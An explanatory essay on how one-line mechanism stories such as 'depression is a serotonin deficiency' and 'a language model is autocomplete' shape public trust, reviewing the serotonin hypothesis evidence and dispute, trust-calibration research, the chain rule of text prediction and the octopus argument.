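# How simplified mechanism stories shaped public trust, from serotonin to stochastic parrots

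## What a one-line mechanism story is, and the two main examples

A one-line mechanism story is a single-sentence account of how something works that people use to decide how far to trust or fear it. Two have reached very large audiences. One is that depression is a deficiency of serotonin, a chemical that nerve cells use to pass signals. The other is that a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots) is autocomplete, a scaled-up version of the phone feature that suggests the next word of a text message. Research has not borne out the serotonin deficiency. Language models do produce text by predicting what comes next, but people draw wrong conclusions from that.

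Many people first hear the serotonin sentence from a teacher, often in the looser form that depression is a "chemical imbalance" that a drug corrects. In *Where do “chemical imbalance” beliefs come from?*, Schroder, Tovey and colleagues (2025) surveyed undergraduates at three American universities. Of the 1,755 who passed an attention check, 73% had heard that a chemical imbalance causes depression, most often in class, then online, from friends and other people, or from a doctor or therapist. Advertisers spread the idea too. *Serotonin and Depression* (Lacasse and Leo, 2005) described American antidepressant campaigns that focused largely on correcting a lack of serotonin.

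A patient who hears the serotonin story has to decide whether to take a pill. In *Recovery from recurrent depression with mindfulness-based cognitive therapy and antidepressants*, an interview study, a patient called Annie said she went on antidepressants because her doctor told her she had less serotonin than other people. Another patient compared the drugs to insulin for diabetics. A third doubted a different treatment, mindfulness (a kind of meditation training), because they could not see how it would help if a chemical imbalance caused the depression. But not everyone needs a story. One participant took "happy pills" without thinking much about what they did, and said, "I just know I don't feel so bad with them."

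The autocomplete sentence appears in beginners' guides. AI/TLDR's *How Do LLMs Work?* (2026) says a language model has "exactly one trick", guessing what text comes next. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI for Humans* has a version for ten-year-olds that starts with the phone keyboard and then advises them to ask the chatbot anything, but confirm what matters with an adult or a book. More harshly, Auchincloss, an interviewee quoted in Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023), called "AI" a misnomer because a word prediction algorithm "can't reason about the world". Critics make much the same point with "stochastic parrot", a 2021 label for a system that joins word forms by probability without reference to meaning. People who think of a chatbot as a parrot may also stop worrying about it. Lin's *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns that this view understates the risks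 from unreliability, scale and misuse.

### Four claims in one sentence

A mechanism consists of a system's parts and the steps by which they produce its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) emphasises organised activity, and excludes a jigsaw puzzle because its pieces are arranged but do nothing.

The same article distinguishes two ways of explaining something, using an expanding balloon as the example. One explanation is that the balloon's temperature rose, which describes its history. The other is that the molecules inside sped up and hit the skin harder, which describes its inner workings. Both are correct, and a person can know one without the other. Many people know that smoking causes lung cancer but couldn't name any of the steps in between. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same distinction between how a capacity came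 to exist and how a system has it now. "Engineers trained it to predict text" describes a language model's history but doesn't explain what happens inside the model when it answers.

One-sentence explanations of drugs and machines tend to merge four claims: what a thing is made of or trained on, what causes a condition, how an intervention acts, and how well it works. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

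Aspirin is an example of how the four differ. The pill is acetylsalicylic acid. According to *Aspirin and tension-type headache* (2007), it inactivates an enzyme, cyclooxygenase, and so reduces the body's production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. Aspirin relieves headaches, but that doesn't mean a lack of aspirin causes them. Nor does it prove that a headache began with too many prostaglandins, since a drug can interrupt pain at a step well after its original cause, such as a cold or a bad night's sleep. We also can't work out from the chemistry how many headaches the pill will relieve, or how fast, without a trial against a placebo. These facts can be discovered in any order. People had been taking aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out, in 1971, that it blocks prostaglandin production.

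The same inference looks more respectable for depression. *The serotonin theory of depression* (Moncrieff et al., 2022) notes that people often assume serotonin must have something to do with the illness if drugs that act on it help. That benefit is at best a clue, because the drugs might help by some other route. The paper mentions an amplified placebo effect and a general blunting of emotion, but the inference would be uncertain even if neither explanation were right. Likewise, evidence against a serotonin deficiency concerns the cause of depression and doesn't show that the drugs fail.

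For language models, the one-line story is roughly that developers trained the model to predict text, so it writes by prediction, so it makes things up, so it is no good at anything that needs thought. This merges an accurate description of the training with a claim about how well the model works, which only tests can settle. Lin gives a medical example with GPT-4, now a very old model. In a 2024 randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored just 2 percentage points above colleagues with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance, although GPT-4 on its own beat those colleagues by 16 points. In a follow-up trial using the same cases, doctor and model each made a separate assessment, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two. The doctors' accuracy rose to 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. The model predicted tokens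 in both trials, and nobody could have worked out any of these figures from that fact.

### The science in brief

Nerve cells pass signals to each other across narrow gaps called synapses. The sending cell releases a chemical messenger, or neurotransmitter, such as serotonin, which crosses the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving cell. A transporter protein then carries much of the serotonin back into the sending cell, a process called reuptake. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as Prozac, Zoloft and Paxil, block the transporter, so serotonin stays in the gap longer. They would slow reuptake just as well in a person with a normal amount of serotonin, so this mechanism doesn't require a shortage.

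A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and can also produce text. The pieces are called tokens, and *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that they are often whole words but can also be parts of words or punctuation marks. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. To produce an answer, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on example answers, on human ratings of its output, or on rewards for success at tasks such as solving a maths problem. Lin stresses that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather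 than just adding a filter to an unchanged model. Companies then build the model into a product that may include web search, stored notes and other software tools. The comparison with a phone keyboard fits pretraining and the token-by-token loop, but it leaves out post-training and the tools added to the product.

### Trust, warranted trust and reliance

Few people who take an SSRI or ask a chatbot for advice could fully explain how it works. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, argued that trust guides people's use of a machine when it is too complex to understand completely. A one-line mechanism story easily substitutes for a full explanation because it takes seconds to learn and feels like understanding.

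Trust is the expectation that a person or thing will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could lose something. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that trust requires this possible loss, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust. Trust also applies to a particular job in a particular setting, and someone who trusts a model in one setting may not trust it in another.

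Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable something is for a given use. Jacovi and colleagues are stricter and require the reliability to cause the trust. One can test this by changing the reliability, at least in thought, and seeing whether the trust changes. Someone who trusts a program for its polished screen would still trust it if its predictions got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even if the program is good. Trust or distrust based only on a one-line mechanism story fails the same test, so it can be right only by luck. A patient who trusts a pill only because it "restores serotonin" would trust it just as much if every trial had found it no better than a placebo, and a reader who dismisses all chatbot answers as autocomplete would still dismiss them if every one were correct.

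Jacovi and colleagues accept that a system's inner workings can justify trust in it, much as a doctor can earn trust by citing good studies for a diagnosis. Trust can also rest on a record of tested behaviour, like that of a doctor whose diagnoses have usually been correct. But the inner workings justify trust only for someone who understands how the system actually reaches its decisions and can judge whether that method is sensible, which a layperson can rarely do from a one-sentence explanation.

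Reliance is behaviour, such as taking the pill or acting on the chatbot's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of AI advice, distinguishes over-reliance, where people accept wrong advice, from under-reliance, where they reject right advice. What people say about trust is a poor guide to either. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), Pal, Duddu and colleagues interviewed eight graduate students in computer science who trusted human teachers more than AI but turned to the AI more often. One student, who knew that the AI made mistakes, said, "I can check it privately without anyone judging me." Eight students' accounts of their own habits show that this happens, but not how common it is. It should still worry anyone who hopes to change behaviour by changing a one-line story about how AI works, because a better understanding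 of the chatbot would not reduce the fear of looking stupid in front of a teacher.

More trust isn't always the right goal either. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes researchers shifting their goal from maximum trust to appropriate reliance. This is difficult with health questions because people without medical knowledge cannot reliably check the answer, so their real decision may be whether to ask a chatbot at all. A slogan about mechanism could influence them most at that point, because they don't yet have an answer to judge.

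### When leaving things out misleads

Every explanation leaves something out, which is not a fault in itself. A subway map, for example, would be less useful if it showed true distances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more detail does not always make a scientific explanation better, and how correct it needs to be depends on its purpose. Under Lin's sharper criterion for claims about language models, a claim becomes a misconception when it drops a distinction and invites a mistaken inference about the system.

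More generally, the test is what someone would conclude about the decision at hand if they believed the sentence, knew little else about the subject, and reasoned sensibly from it. The sentence is a harmless simplification if their conclusion is true, or close enough to true for that decision. It misleads, even if every word of it is true, when their conclusion is false and a fuller or more accurate account would have prevented the mistake.

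"SSRIs slow the reuptake of serotonin" omits nearly everything that happens in the brain afterwards, but it gives a patient no reason to conclude anything false about where the depression came from or what else might help. "Depression is a serotonin deficiency" can mislead, as it did the patient who doubted mindfulness. If the trouble is a missing chemical, talking and meditating seem irrelevant. Yet Schroder and colleagues note that medication and psychotherapy have largely equivalent effects in most cases of depression.

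"A chatbot predicts the next token" can lead to sound or unsound conclusions. It is a good reason to check a chatbot's answers, since a program that works this way might write something false in fluent prose. But it doesn't follow that the program is useless for exact work. GeneGPT, an early system that let a language model query genetics databases, still worked by predicting tokens, and it scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where, Lin reports, models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

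The effect of a one-line story also depends a lot on what the hearer already believed. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalysed their data. Asked what a chatbot does with a question, 45% answered that it looks up the exact answer in a database, and only 28% that it guesses which words should come next. Regular users did no better, at 27%. The reanalysis suggests that believing in a database leads people to trust the answers too much, which is plausible, but the poll's figures on beliefs cannot establish it. For someone among the 45%, "it's autocomplete" replaces a false picture with a truer and probably safer one, but it isn't enough of an explanation for someone trying to judge whether such systems could do a scientist's work or serious damage.

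## The serotonin hypothesis of depression and what the evidence shows

The serotonin hypothesis, the proposal that lowered serotonin activity causes or contributes to depression, began as an attempt to explain why certain drugs changed people's moods. Nobody had designed those drugs for depression. In the early 1950s researchers were testing iproniazid against tuberculosis, and *How three different theories of depression converge at inflammation* reports that they noticed odd side effects: euphoria, better sleep and better appetite. Another drug, imipramine, failed to calm agitated psychotic patients as chemists had hoped, but Hirschfeld (2000), in *History and Evolution of the Monoamine Hypothesis of Depression*, describes a remarkable effect on some who were also depressed.

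Pharmacologists then worked out how these drugs affected the monoamines, a family of chemical messengers that includes serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline (called norepinephrine in America). Iproniazid blocks monoamine oxidase, an enzyme that breaks monoamines down, so more of them remain available. Imipramine does not block that enzyme, which at first cast doubt on the idea that antidepressants work by making more monoamines available. But it slows the reuptake of noradrenaline and serotonin, which has a similar effect. Reserpine, a blood pressure drug, also seemed to support the idea, because it empties nerve cells' stores of monoamines and some patients who took it became depressed.

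The reserpine evidence was always mixed. In a 1957 animal experiment, a chemical that the body turns into noradrenaline reversed reserpine's effects, but one that it turns into serotonin did not. Researchers have since also challenged the link between reserpine and depression, according to the National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research.

In the early 1960s Swedish researchers found a way to make monoamines such as serotonin fluoresce under a microscope, and by 1964 they had mapped the cells that contain them in the rat brain. The serotonin cells sit in a small part of the brainstem and send fibres through much of the rest of the brain, so serotonin could plausibly affect mood and many other functions.

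Joseph Schildkraut, an American psychiatrist, began his training intending to become a psychoanalyst but changed direction when he saw what the new drugs did for depressed patients. In *The Catecholamine Hypothesis of Affective Disorders*, Schildkraut (1965) proposed that some depressions, perhaps all, are associated with a shortage of noradrenaline at certain receptors in the brain. He cautioned in the abstract that the shortage might be absolute or relative, that the drug data came mainly from animals, that the clinical findings were inconclusive, and that nobody could yet confirm or reject the hypothesis. He also wrote that one could not rigorously infer the nature of the illness from the action of the drugs. He did claim that the idea had "considerable heuristic value", meaning that it gave researchers and doctors a way to organise what they had seen.

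Two years later the British psychiatrist Alec Coppen made the case for serotonin, based partly on a 1963 study. He and two colleagues had given depressed patients an iproniazid-type drug together with tryptophan, the amino acid from which the body makes serotonin, and their symptoms eased. Coppen hedged too, and his review also considered noradrenaline, excess cortisol and disturbed body salts. *Fifty years on* (Jauhar, Cowen and Browning, 2023) quotes his warning that what the drugs do might be "quite unrelated to aetiological factors", meaning the causes of most depressions.

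In *The Catecholamine Hypothesis*, a memoir from late in his career, Schildkraut recalled that his paper set the agenda for 25 years of biological research on depression. He added that its ideas eventually reached popular culture as talk of "chemical imbalances", which he thought was good because it lessened stigma.

### From what a drug does to what causes the illness

Drugs that raise monoamines relieve depression, and a drug that depletes them seems to bring it on. Schildkraut and Coppen both distrusted the inference that depression must therefore come from a shortage of monoamines. That inference holds only if a treatment works by reversing the original fault, which people don't assume when aspirin relieves a headache.

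Hirschfeld points out that antidepressants also help people with panic disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and bulimia, so the same inference would make each of these a monoamine deficiency too. Not all drugs that boost serotonin or noradrenaline signalling relieve depression, either. Lacasse and Leo mention a more direct test, in which high doses of tryptophan did not relieve depression even though they produce huge increases in brain serotonin. Coppen's patients, however, had improved on tryptophan combined with another drug. *From Serotonin to Neuroplasticity* adds the case of tianeptine, which it classes as an enhancer of the serotonin transporter. Such a drug should leave less serotonin between the cells, yet tianeptine didn't make healthy people depressed.

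SSRIs usually block the serotonin transporter within hours, and side effects can start within hours or days, but mood takes several weeks to lift. If a lack of serotonin in the synapse directly caused low mood, raising it should help the same day. The delay doesn't refute every version of the hypothesis, because iron tablets also take weeks to cure iron-deficiency anaemia, even though the shortage is real. But some slower process has to link the extra serotonin to the better mood.

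One possible explanation for the delay in antidepressants' effects is that serotonin cells initially limit their own activity. They carry receptors, called autoreceptors, that detect serotonin and reduce the cell's firing. A sudden rise in serotonin therefore makes the cells fire less, and their firing recovers only as treatment continues. Schildkraut's group saw something similar with noradrenaline in rats, where a single dose of imipramine reduced its release but three weeks of doses gradually increased it. Other researchers point to neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to form and rearrange connections. *Serotonin's Role in Mental Health Is More Complex than We Thought* (Hlavinka, 2026) reports that long-term SSRI use is associated with higher activity of a protein that promotes neuroplasticity. In all of these explanations, the benefit comes from how the brain adapts to the drug, and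 a brain that had never lacked serotonin could adapt in the same way.

Adjustments like these preserved the monoamine hypotheses but made them hard to test. In *The Structure of Psychopharmacological Revolutions*, Healy (1987) argued that the hypotheses had become impossible to refute in practice, though not in principle, and had survived without convincing evidence.

### Looking for the shortage itself

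Researchers can't sample the serotonin in a living person's synapses, so they look for indirect signs. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a 2022 paper by Joanna Moncrieff and five co-authors that made news worldwide, is an umbrella review, which collects existing systematic reviews and meta-analyses on one question. The reviewers searched the literature up to December 2020, found 361 publications and kept 17, which covered six kinds of evidence.

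The body breaks serotonin down into a substance called 5-HIAA, which researchers can measure in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. If depressed people had less serotonin to break down, they should have less 5-HIAA. The larger of two meta-analyses covered 1,002 people and found almost no difference between those with depression and those without (g = 0.06). Here, g is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

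Blood is easier to collect, and three studies measured serotonin in the plasma of a total of 1,869 postmenopausal women. Those with depression had somewhat less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Among women who took no antidepressants, the depressed and the non-depressed had similar levels. Women on antidepressants had lower levels whether or not they were depressed, so the drugs probably account for the difference. Plasma serotonin is not a strong test of the hypothesis, though, because only about 2% of the body's serotonin is in the brain. Möller and Falkai (2023), in *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?*, object that the level in plasma doesn't reflect the level in the brain.

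Two more tests use positron emission tomography (PET), a brain scan in which researchers inject a radioactive tracer that sticks to a chosen protein and measure how much of it sticks. One test measures the 5-HT1A receptor, which acts as a brake on serotonin cells, so the reviewers reasoned that too many of these receptors could cause a shortage. The other measures the serotonin transporter, which could cause a shortage by carrying too much serotonin away. Most of the studies found that depressed people had the same amount of each protein as healthy people or, in some brain areas, less of it (the largest samples were 561 people for the receptor and 1,845 for the transporter). Taken at face value, the lower amounts would mean more serotonin activity in depression. The reviewers gave that reading very low certainty, because many of the patients had taken antidepressants.

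Taking the findings at face value may be wrong in both cases. In *A leaky umbrella has little value*, a reply by 35 researchers, Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues (2023) point out that most 5-HT1A receptors sit on the cells that receive serotonin, not the cells that release it, and fewer receptors on the receiving cells would mean a weaker signal. The receptor result also depends on the method. Most groups compare the brain area of interest with a region that they assume has none of the receptor, and they find less binding in depression. One group that sampled arterial blood instead found more binding, and found the same in a second set of patients.

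Having less of the transporter could simply mean having fewer serotonin cells. Past drug treatment does not fully explain the lower levels, since 149 of the 364 patients in one of the meta-analyses had never had any. Svensson, Svanborg and colleagues (2021), in the Swedish study *Serotonin transporter availability increases in patients recovering from a depressive episode*, scanned 17 patients before and after a course of internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy. If more transporter just meant less serotonin, the increase would mean that these patients were losing serotonin as they got better.

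The genetic tests concern a stretch of DNA that comes in a short and a long version and affects how much serotonin transporter a person makes. Researchers suspected that the short version raised the risk of depression. This fits poorly with a deficiency theory, because the short version leads to less transporter, which should leave more serotonin in the synapse. Still, several early meta-analyses found a link, including one from 2016 that found an odds ratio of 1.16 for each copy of the short version, where 1 means no association. A 2019 study of 115,257 people from two genetic databanks found an odds ratio of 1.000.

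By that time many researchers had moved to a subtler idea, that the short version harms only people under stress. Meta-analyses with tens of thousands of participants seemed to confirm it. But the 2019 analysis found no interaction with childhood trauma. A collaboration that reanalysed the original data from 31 studies, with 43,165 people, found no clear interaction with stressful life events either (odds ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.21). This is the most solid result in the umbrella review. It is also a reason for caution about the other results, because the earlier studies it contradicts had agreed with one another quite well.

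It rules out one gene variant, however, but not a role for serotonin. Jauhar and colleagues call the single-gene approach antiquated, since the inherited risk of depression is spread over many variants with tiny effects. In 2025 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, an international research network, compared more than 688,000 people with depression with over four million without it and reported 697 genetic associations in the journal *Cell*. The genes involved overlap with the targets of antidepressants more than chance would predict. This is some evidence that the biology those drugs act on is involved in depression, but many of the drugs act on several chemical messengers, and a list of risk genes can't show whether anyone is short of serotonin.

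### The tryptophan depletion dispute

Five of the six tests compare people without changing their serotonin. The sixth, tryptophan depletion, deliberately lowers serotonin to see what happens to mood, and the two sides disagree most about this evidence.

In acute tryptophan depletion, a volunteer fasts overnight and then drinks a mixture of amino acids without tryptophan. These amino acids compete with the remaining tryptophan for the carrier that takes them all into the brain. Tryptophan in the blood drops by about 80% within a few hours, and the brain makes less serotonin. On another day the volunteer takes a balanced drink, and in the better studies neither the volunteer nor the researcher knows which drink is which. Some scientists doubt that the method changes serotonin reliably, or that it changes only serotonin, since it may also affect blood vessels in the brain. Crockett, Clark and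 colleagues (2012) defended the method in *Converging evidence for central 5-HT effects in acute tryptophan depletion*.

Both sides rely on the same 2007 meta-analysis. These are its results for studies in which each person took both drinks. A negative number means mood fell further after the drink without tryptophan.

| Group | Number of people | Effect on mood (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
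| Healthy, no family history of depression | 259 | −0.19 | −0.43 to 0.05 |
| Healthy, with a family history | 75 | −0.56 | −1.00 to −0.13 |
| Recovered from depression, not on antidepressants | 97 | −1.90 | −3.02 to −0.78 |
| Recovered from depression, on antidepressants | 83 | −0.49 | −0.89 to −0.10 |

*The serotonin theory of depression* reports the −1.90 in its results table but describes the mood reduction in people with a diagnosis of depression as only "slightly greater" than after the sham drink. Jauhar and colleagues rightly object to this wording, because an effect of nearly two standard deviations is very large. They concede that the estimate is uncertain, since several of the eight samples came from one research group and the confidence interval is wide. Without one outlying study, the effect drops to −1.06, which is still large. They also object that the reviewers left out a 2012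 study that combined depletion with brain scans and found an effect in people who had recently recovered.

In *Contradictory responses to our review of serotonin and depression*, Moncrieff (2023) answers that these findings predate 2007, involve at most 180 patients, may count some people twice and come mostly from people who were using or had used antidepressants. She adds that later studies contradict them. The umbrella review examined the ten most recent trials. Eight tested healthy volunteers and found no effect, which neither side would dispute, and only two tested people with a history of depression. One of these, with 15 people who had just spent twelve weeks on an SSRI, found no effect. The other, with 64 people in remission, reported a difference, but mainly because mood improved after the sham drink. These two trials are weak evidence that later studies contradict the earlier findings,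 but they don't confirm those findings either.

She suggests that years on an SSRI may leave the brain sensitive to a sudden drop in serotonin, in which case depletion would expose an effect of treatment and not a cause of the illness. The table gives this idea only mixed support, since people who were on antidepressants at the time reacted less than those who weren't. A smaller study of 20 recovered patients, described in *A Comprehensive Review of Nutritional Influences on the Serotonergic System*, found a temporary relapse after a 100-gram dose of the drink and hardly any effect after 50 grams. The difference between doses makes chance a less likely explanation, but all 20 patients had earlier responded well to SSRIs, so the study can't rule out her explanation. A depletion study of people who had recovered without ever taking an antidepressant would help a great deal in testing it.

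Much of the dispute is about which hypothesis is being tested. Moncrieff thinks the real test is whether depletion causes depression in people who have never been depressed, and it doesn't. Jauhar, Cowen and Browning accept that it doesn't, and conclude that low serotonin is neither necessary nor sufficient for depression. They defend a narrower claim, that a fall in serotonin can bring on a relapse in people who are already vulnerable. The results from healthy volunteers don't count against that claim, just as people who can eat peanuts safely aren't evidence against peanut allergy. Those results don't quite settle the broader claim either, because a few hours of low serotonin doesn't closely reproduce a shortage lasting months.

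### What the critics add

Jauhar and colleagues also cite evidence that the umbrella review left out. The most straightforward is the level of tryptophan in the blood, which limits how much serotonin the brain can make. One meta-analysis found lower levels in people with depression (g = −0.45), with a larger difference in those not taking medication (g = −0.84). But Plöderl (2024), in *Re-analysis of a meta-analysis about tryptophan and depression*, reanalyzed one of the analyses in this dispute, found major problems with its methods, and concluded that the data are also compatible with no difference. Even if the difference is real, it might not start in the brain. *The tryptophan catabolite or kynurenine pathway in major depressive and bipolar disorder*, a meta-analysis that also found lower tryptophan, suggests that low levels of albumin, a common blood protein, may explain it.

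A second line of evidence comes from the hormone prolactin. Drugs that block the serotonin transporter normally make the pituitary gland release prolactin, so the size of the response roughly indicates how well the serotonin system works. Jauhar, Cowen and Browning found four studies that measured this response in unmedicated depressed patients, and it was weaker than normal in all four.

The newest method comes closest to measuring what the hypothesis describes. Researchers give a PET tracer that binds to another serotonin receptor, then a dose of amphetamine, which makes nerve cells release serotonin. The serotonin pushes some of the tracer off the receptors, and the scan shows how much. In a study published in 2023, 17 people who were in a depressive episode and not on antidepressants released less serotonin than healthy people did. This is the best direct evidence so far that serotonin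 release is reduced in depression, but it comes from one small study in which some of the patients had Parkinson's disease and the control group was not the same age. Hlavinka was still citing this study and the same weaknesses three years later.

The critics' complaint about method is also fair. The reviewers adapted a standard scale for grading evidence after they had registered their plan. Their version marked down studies that found an effect for possible interference from antidepressants, but not studies that found none, although the drugs can hide a difference as easily as create one. This matters for the 5-HIAA evidence, because many patients had stopped their medication only two to four weeks before the test. The reviewed studies were also weak, since 11 of the 17 met fewer than half the criteria on a quality checklist.

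Moncrieff replies that her team used well-accepted methods, and that even if every criticism were correct, there would still be no established link between low serotonin and depression. She is right about a deficiency, because faults in the review aren't evidence that one exists. But the faults do weaken the review's wider conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of any association between serotonin and depression.

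### A deficiency, a role for serotonin, and whether the drugs work

The two camps disagree less about the simple deficiency account than the titles of their papers suggest. Philip Cowen, who signed the reply, told Hlavinka that serotonin is probably playing a role in depression but is "not the main factor". Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *The serotonin hypothesis of depression*, agree that the serotonin system probably has some complex and poorly understood part in emotion, but they distinguish this from the claim that low serotonin causes depression. *Rethinking Serotonin in Depression*, an editorial from 2026, argues that doctors should retire the deficit account. It points out that if depression were a serotonin deficiency, doctors would measure serotonin before prescribing. They don't, because the available tests correlate poorly with symptoms. Nobody in this dispute defends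 the claim that depression is a serotonin deficiency, and nothing published since 2022 has shown it to be true.

Researchers have not settled whether serotonin plays some part in depression, though many assume that it does. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, a 2026 review, calls it widely accepted that impaired signalling by serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine underlies the symptoms. *Neurochemical and Energetic Alterations in Depression*, also from 2026, lists more than ten brain areas in which PET studies have found less binding to serotonin receptors or transporters, but these results are as ambiguous as the earlier ones. The relapses after tryptophan depletion are still the best reason to think serotonin has a causal role, at least in people who have been depressed before.

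It is less clear what the role would be. One suggestion is that serotonin carries information about how good or bad events are likely to be, which depressed people tend to misjudge. Jauhar, Cowen and Browning discuss several versions of this idea and regard none as firmly established. Serotonin also helps to regulate mood and responses to threats, so it is a modest claim that it plays "some role" in depression.

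Möller and Falkai cite a 2018 network meta-analysis by Cipriani and colleagues as evidence on whether SSRIs work. It pooled 522 trials of 21 antidepressants, including most of the common SSRIs. All 21 beat placebo, by an average of about 0.3 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person on the drug ends up better off than about 62% of people on placebo, compared with 50% if the drug had no effect. This benefit is real but modest, and the average doesn't show how it varies from person to person. Hlavinka reports an estimate that at least 30% of people with depression don't respond to various types of SSRI.

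Moncrieff calls the difference from placebo marginal and doubts that it comes from correcting anything. She favours emotional blunting or an amplified placebo effect, which could arise if patients notice side effects and realise they are on the real drug. Both are reasonable explanations for the 0.3 difference, but the absence of a serotonin deficiency doesn't make either of them true. *The Serotonin Fixation*, a commentary by senior psychiatrists in Psychiatric Times, says that the way SSRIs act is "no index of safety and efficacy".

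Some of her critics make the same mistake in the other direction, drawing the inference that Coppen warned against in 1967. Jauhar and colleagues end their reply by saying that the proven efficacy of SSRIs lends credibility to a role for serotonin in depression, and Möller and Falkai suggest that SSRI trials could count in favour of the theory.

Moncrieff has better support for saying that nobody knows exactly what antidepressants do to the brain, and that patients might decide differently if they knew this. The umbrella review raises the possibility that long-term use lowers serotonin as the brain compensates for the drug. The evidence is a link between antidepressant use and lower serotonin in blood plasma, some signs of reduced 5-HIAA after long treatment, and animal experiments. Trials that last a couple of months are too short to settle whether this happens.

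## "Autocomplete", "stochastic parrot" and how language models produce text

Unlike the serotonin story, the autocomplete story starts from a true description of how the program writes. The mathematics of predicting text is short, and it shows why we can conclude so little from that description.

### The chain rule

A language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole text:

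P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∏ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ is the second, and so on. The vertical bar means "given", and ∏ means "multiply the terms for every t from 1 to n". This formula is the chain rule.

Suppose each word in the text "birds eat seeds" is one token, and a model gives "birds" a probability of 0.01 as the first word, "eat" a probability of 0.2 after "birds", and "seeds" a probability of 0.3 after "birds eat". The whole text then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0006. If "trains" has a probability of 0.00001 after "birds eat", then "birds eat trains" is 30,000 times less likely than "birds eat seeds".

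The chain rule holds for every probability distribution over texts, wherever the texts come from. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, in which P(x₂ | x₁) is P(x₁, x₂) divided by P(x₁). For three words, the product becomes

P(x₁) × P(x₁, x₂)/P(x₁) × P(x₁, x₂, x₃)/P(x₁, x₂)

Everything cancels except P(x₁, x₂, x₃), the probability of the whole text. Longer texts work the same way.

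The formula also fits one person's writing. With a complete list of the letters Jane Austen might have written, and the probability of each, you could calculate how likely each next word is after any opening words. A machine that chose words one at a time using those probabilities would produce each letter with the same probability as Austen. Austen herself might have thought of her last line first, or spent an hour deciding what to tell her sister. The formula would still fit, because it describes only the finished letters, so its fit doesn't show that she wrote the way autocomplete does.

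### Objective, output and inner process

When people say that a model "predicts the next token", they may mean how developers trained it, how it generates text, or what happens inside it.

In pretraining, the penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. This rewards good predictions however the model arrives at them, just as an exam can give full marks both to a student who memorised past papers and to one who learned the subject.

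The output procedure turns the probabilities into text. A product can take the most likely token every time, or draw at random so that less likely tokens sometimes appear. Lin points out that bland chatbot prose usually reflects product choices like this one and isn't a mathematical consequence of training on the whole internet.

The inner process is whatever the network computes between taking in the text and giving the probabilities. After "36 + 59 =", the best prediction is "95". A program could predict this because the sum was in its training text or because it does the addition. Both programs would have the same objective and output procedure, so we can't tell from these which kind of program we have. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes a question to a model as a request to say how a fragment of text might go on. That describes a task, which can be easy or extremely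 hard, since a program has to produce a proof to continue a text like "Here is a correct proof of the theorem" well.

### The octopus argument

The best-known argument that predicting text can't lead to understanding comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs, each linking an expression to a communicative intent, which is something a speaker wants to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering that intent. They argue that a program given only expressions lacks the information to learn the pairs, however much text it gets.

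In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one of them, B, replies to the other, A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the reply "Cool idea, great job!" can pass as B's, because B often replied that way to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

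The octopus almost certainly couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, but it's much less clear that its advice would have to be useless. Plenty of text describes what bears do and how to build things, and people who have never seen a bear can give sensible advice about them from reading. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant because people always have new things to say, so an octopus that doesn't understand meaning "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". They assume that memorising is the only alternative to understanding, but a pocket calculator can do sums that nobody has ever typed into it without understanding anything about numbers.

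Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn what the programs do, because it never sees one run. But public Java code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input, and they concede that a learner equipped to interpret those tests could in principle learn the meaning of Java from them. Ordinary text contains similar clues, such as worked sums and questions followed by answers, so being "trained only on form" rules out less learning about meaning than the phrase suggests.

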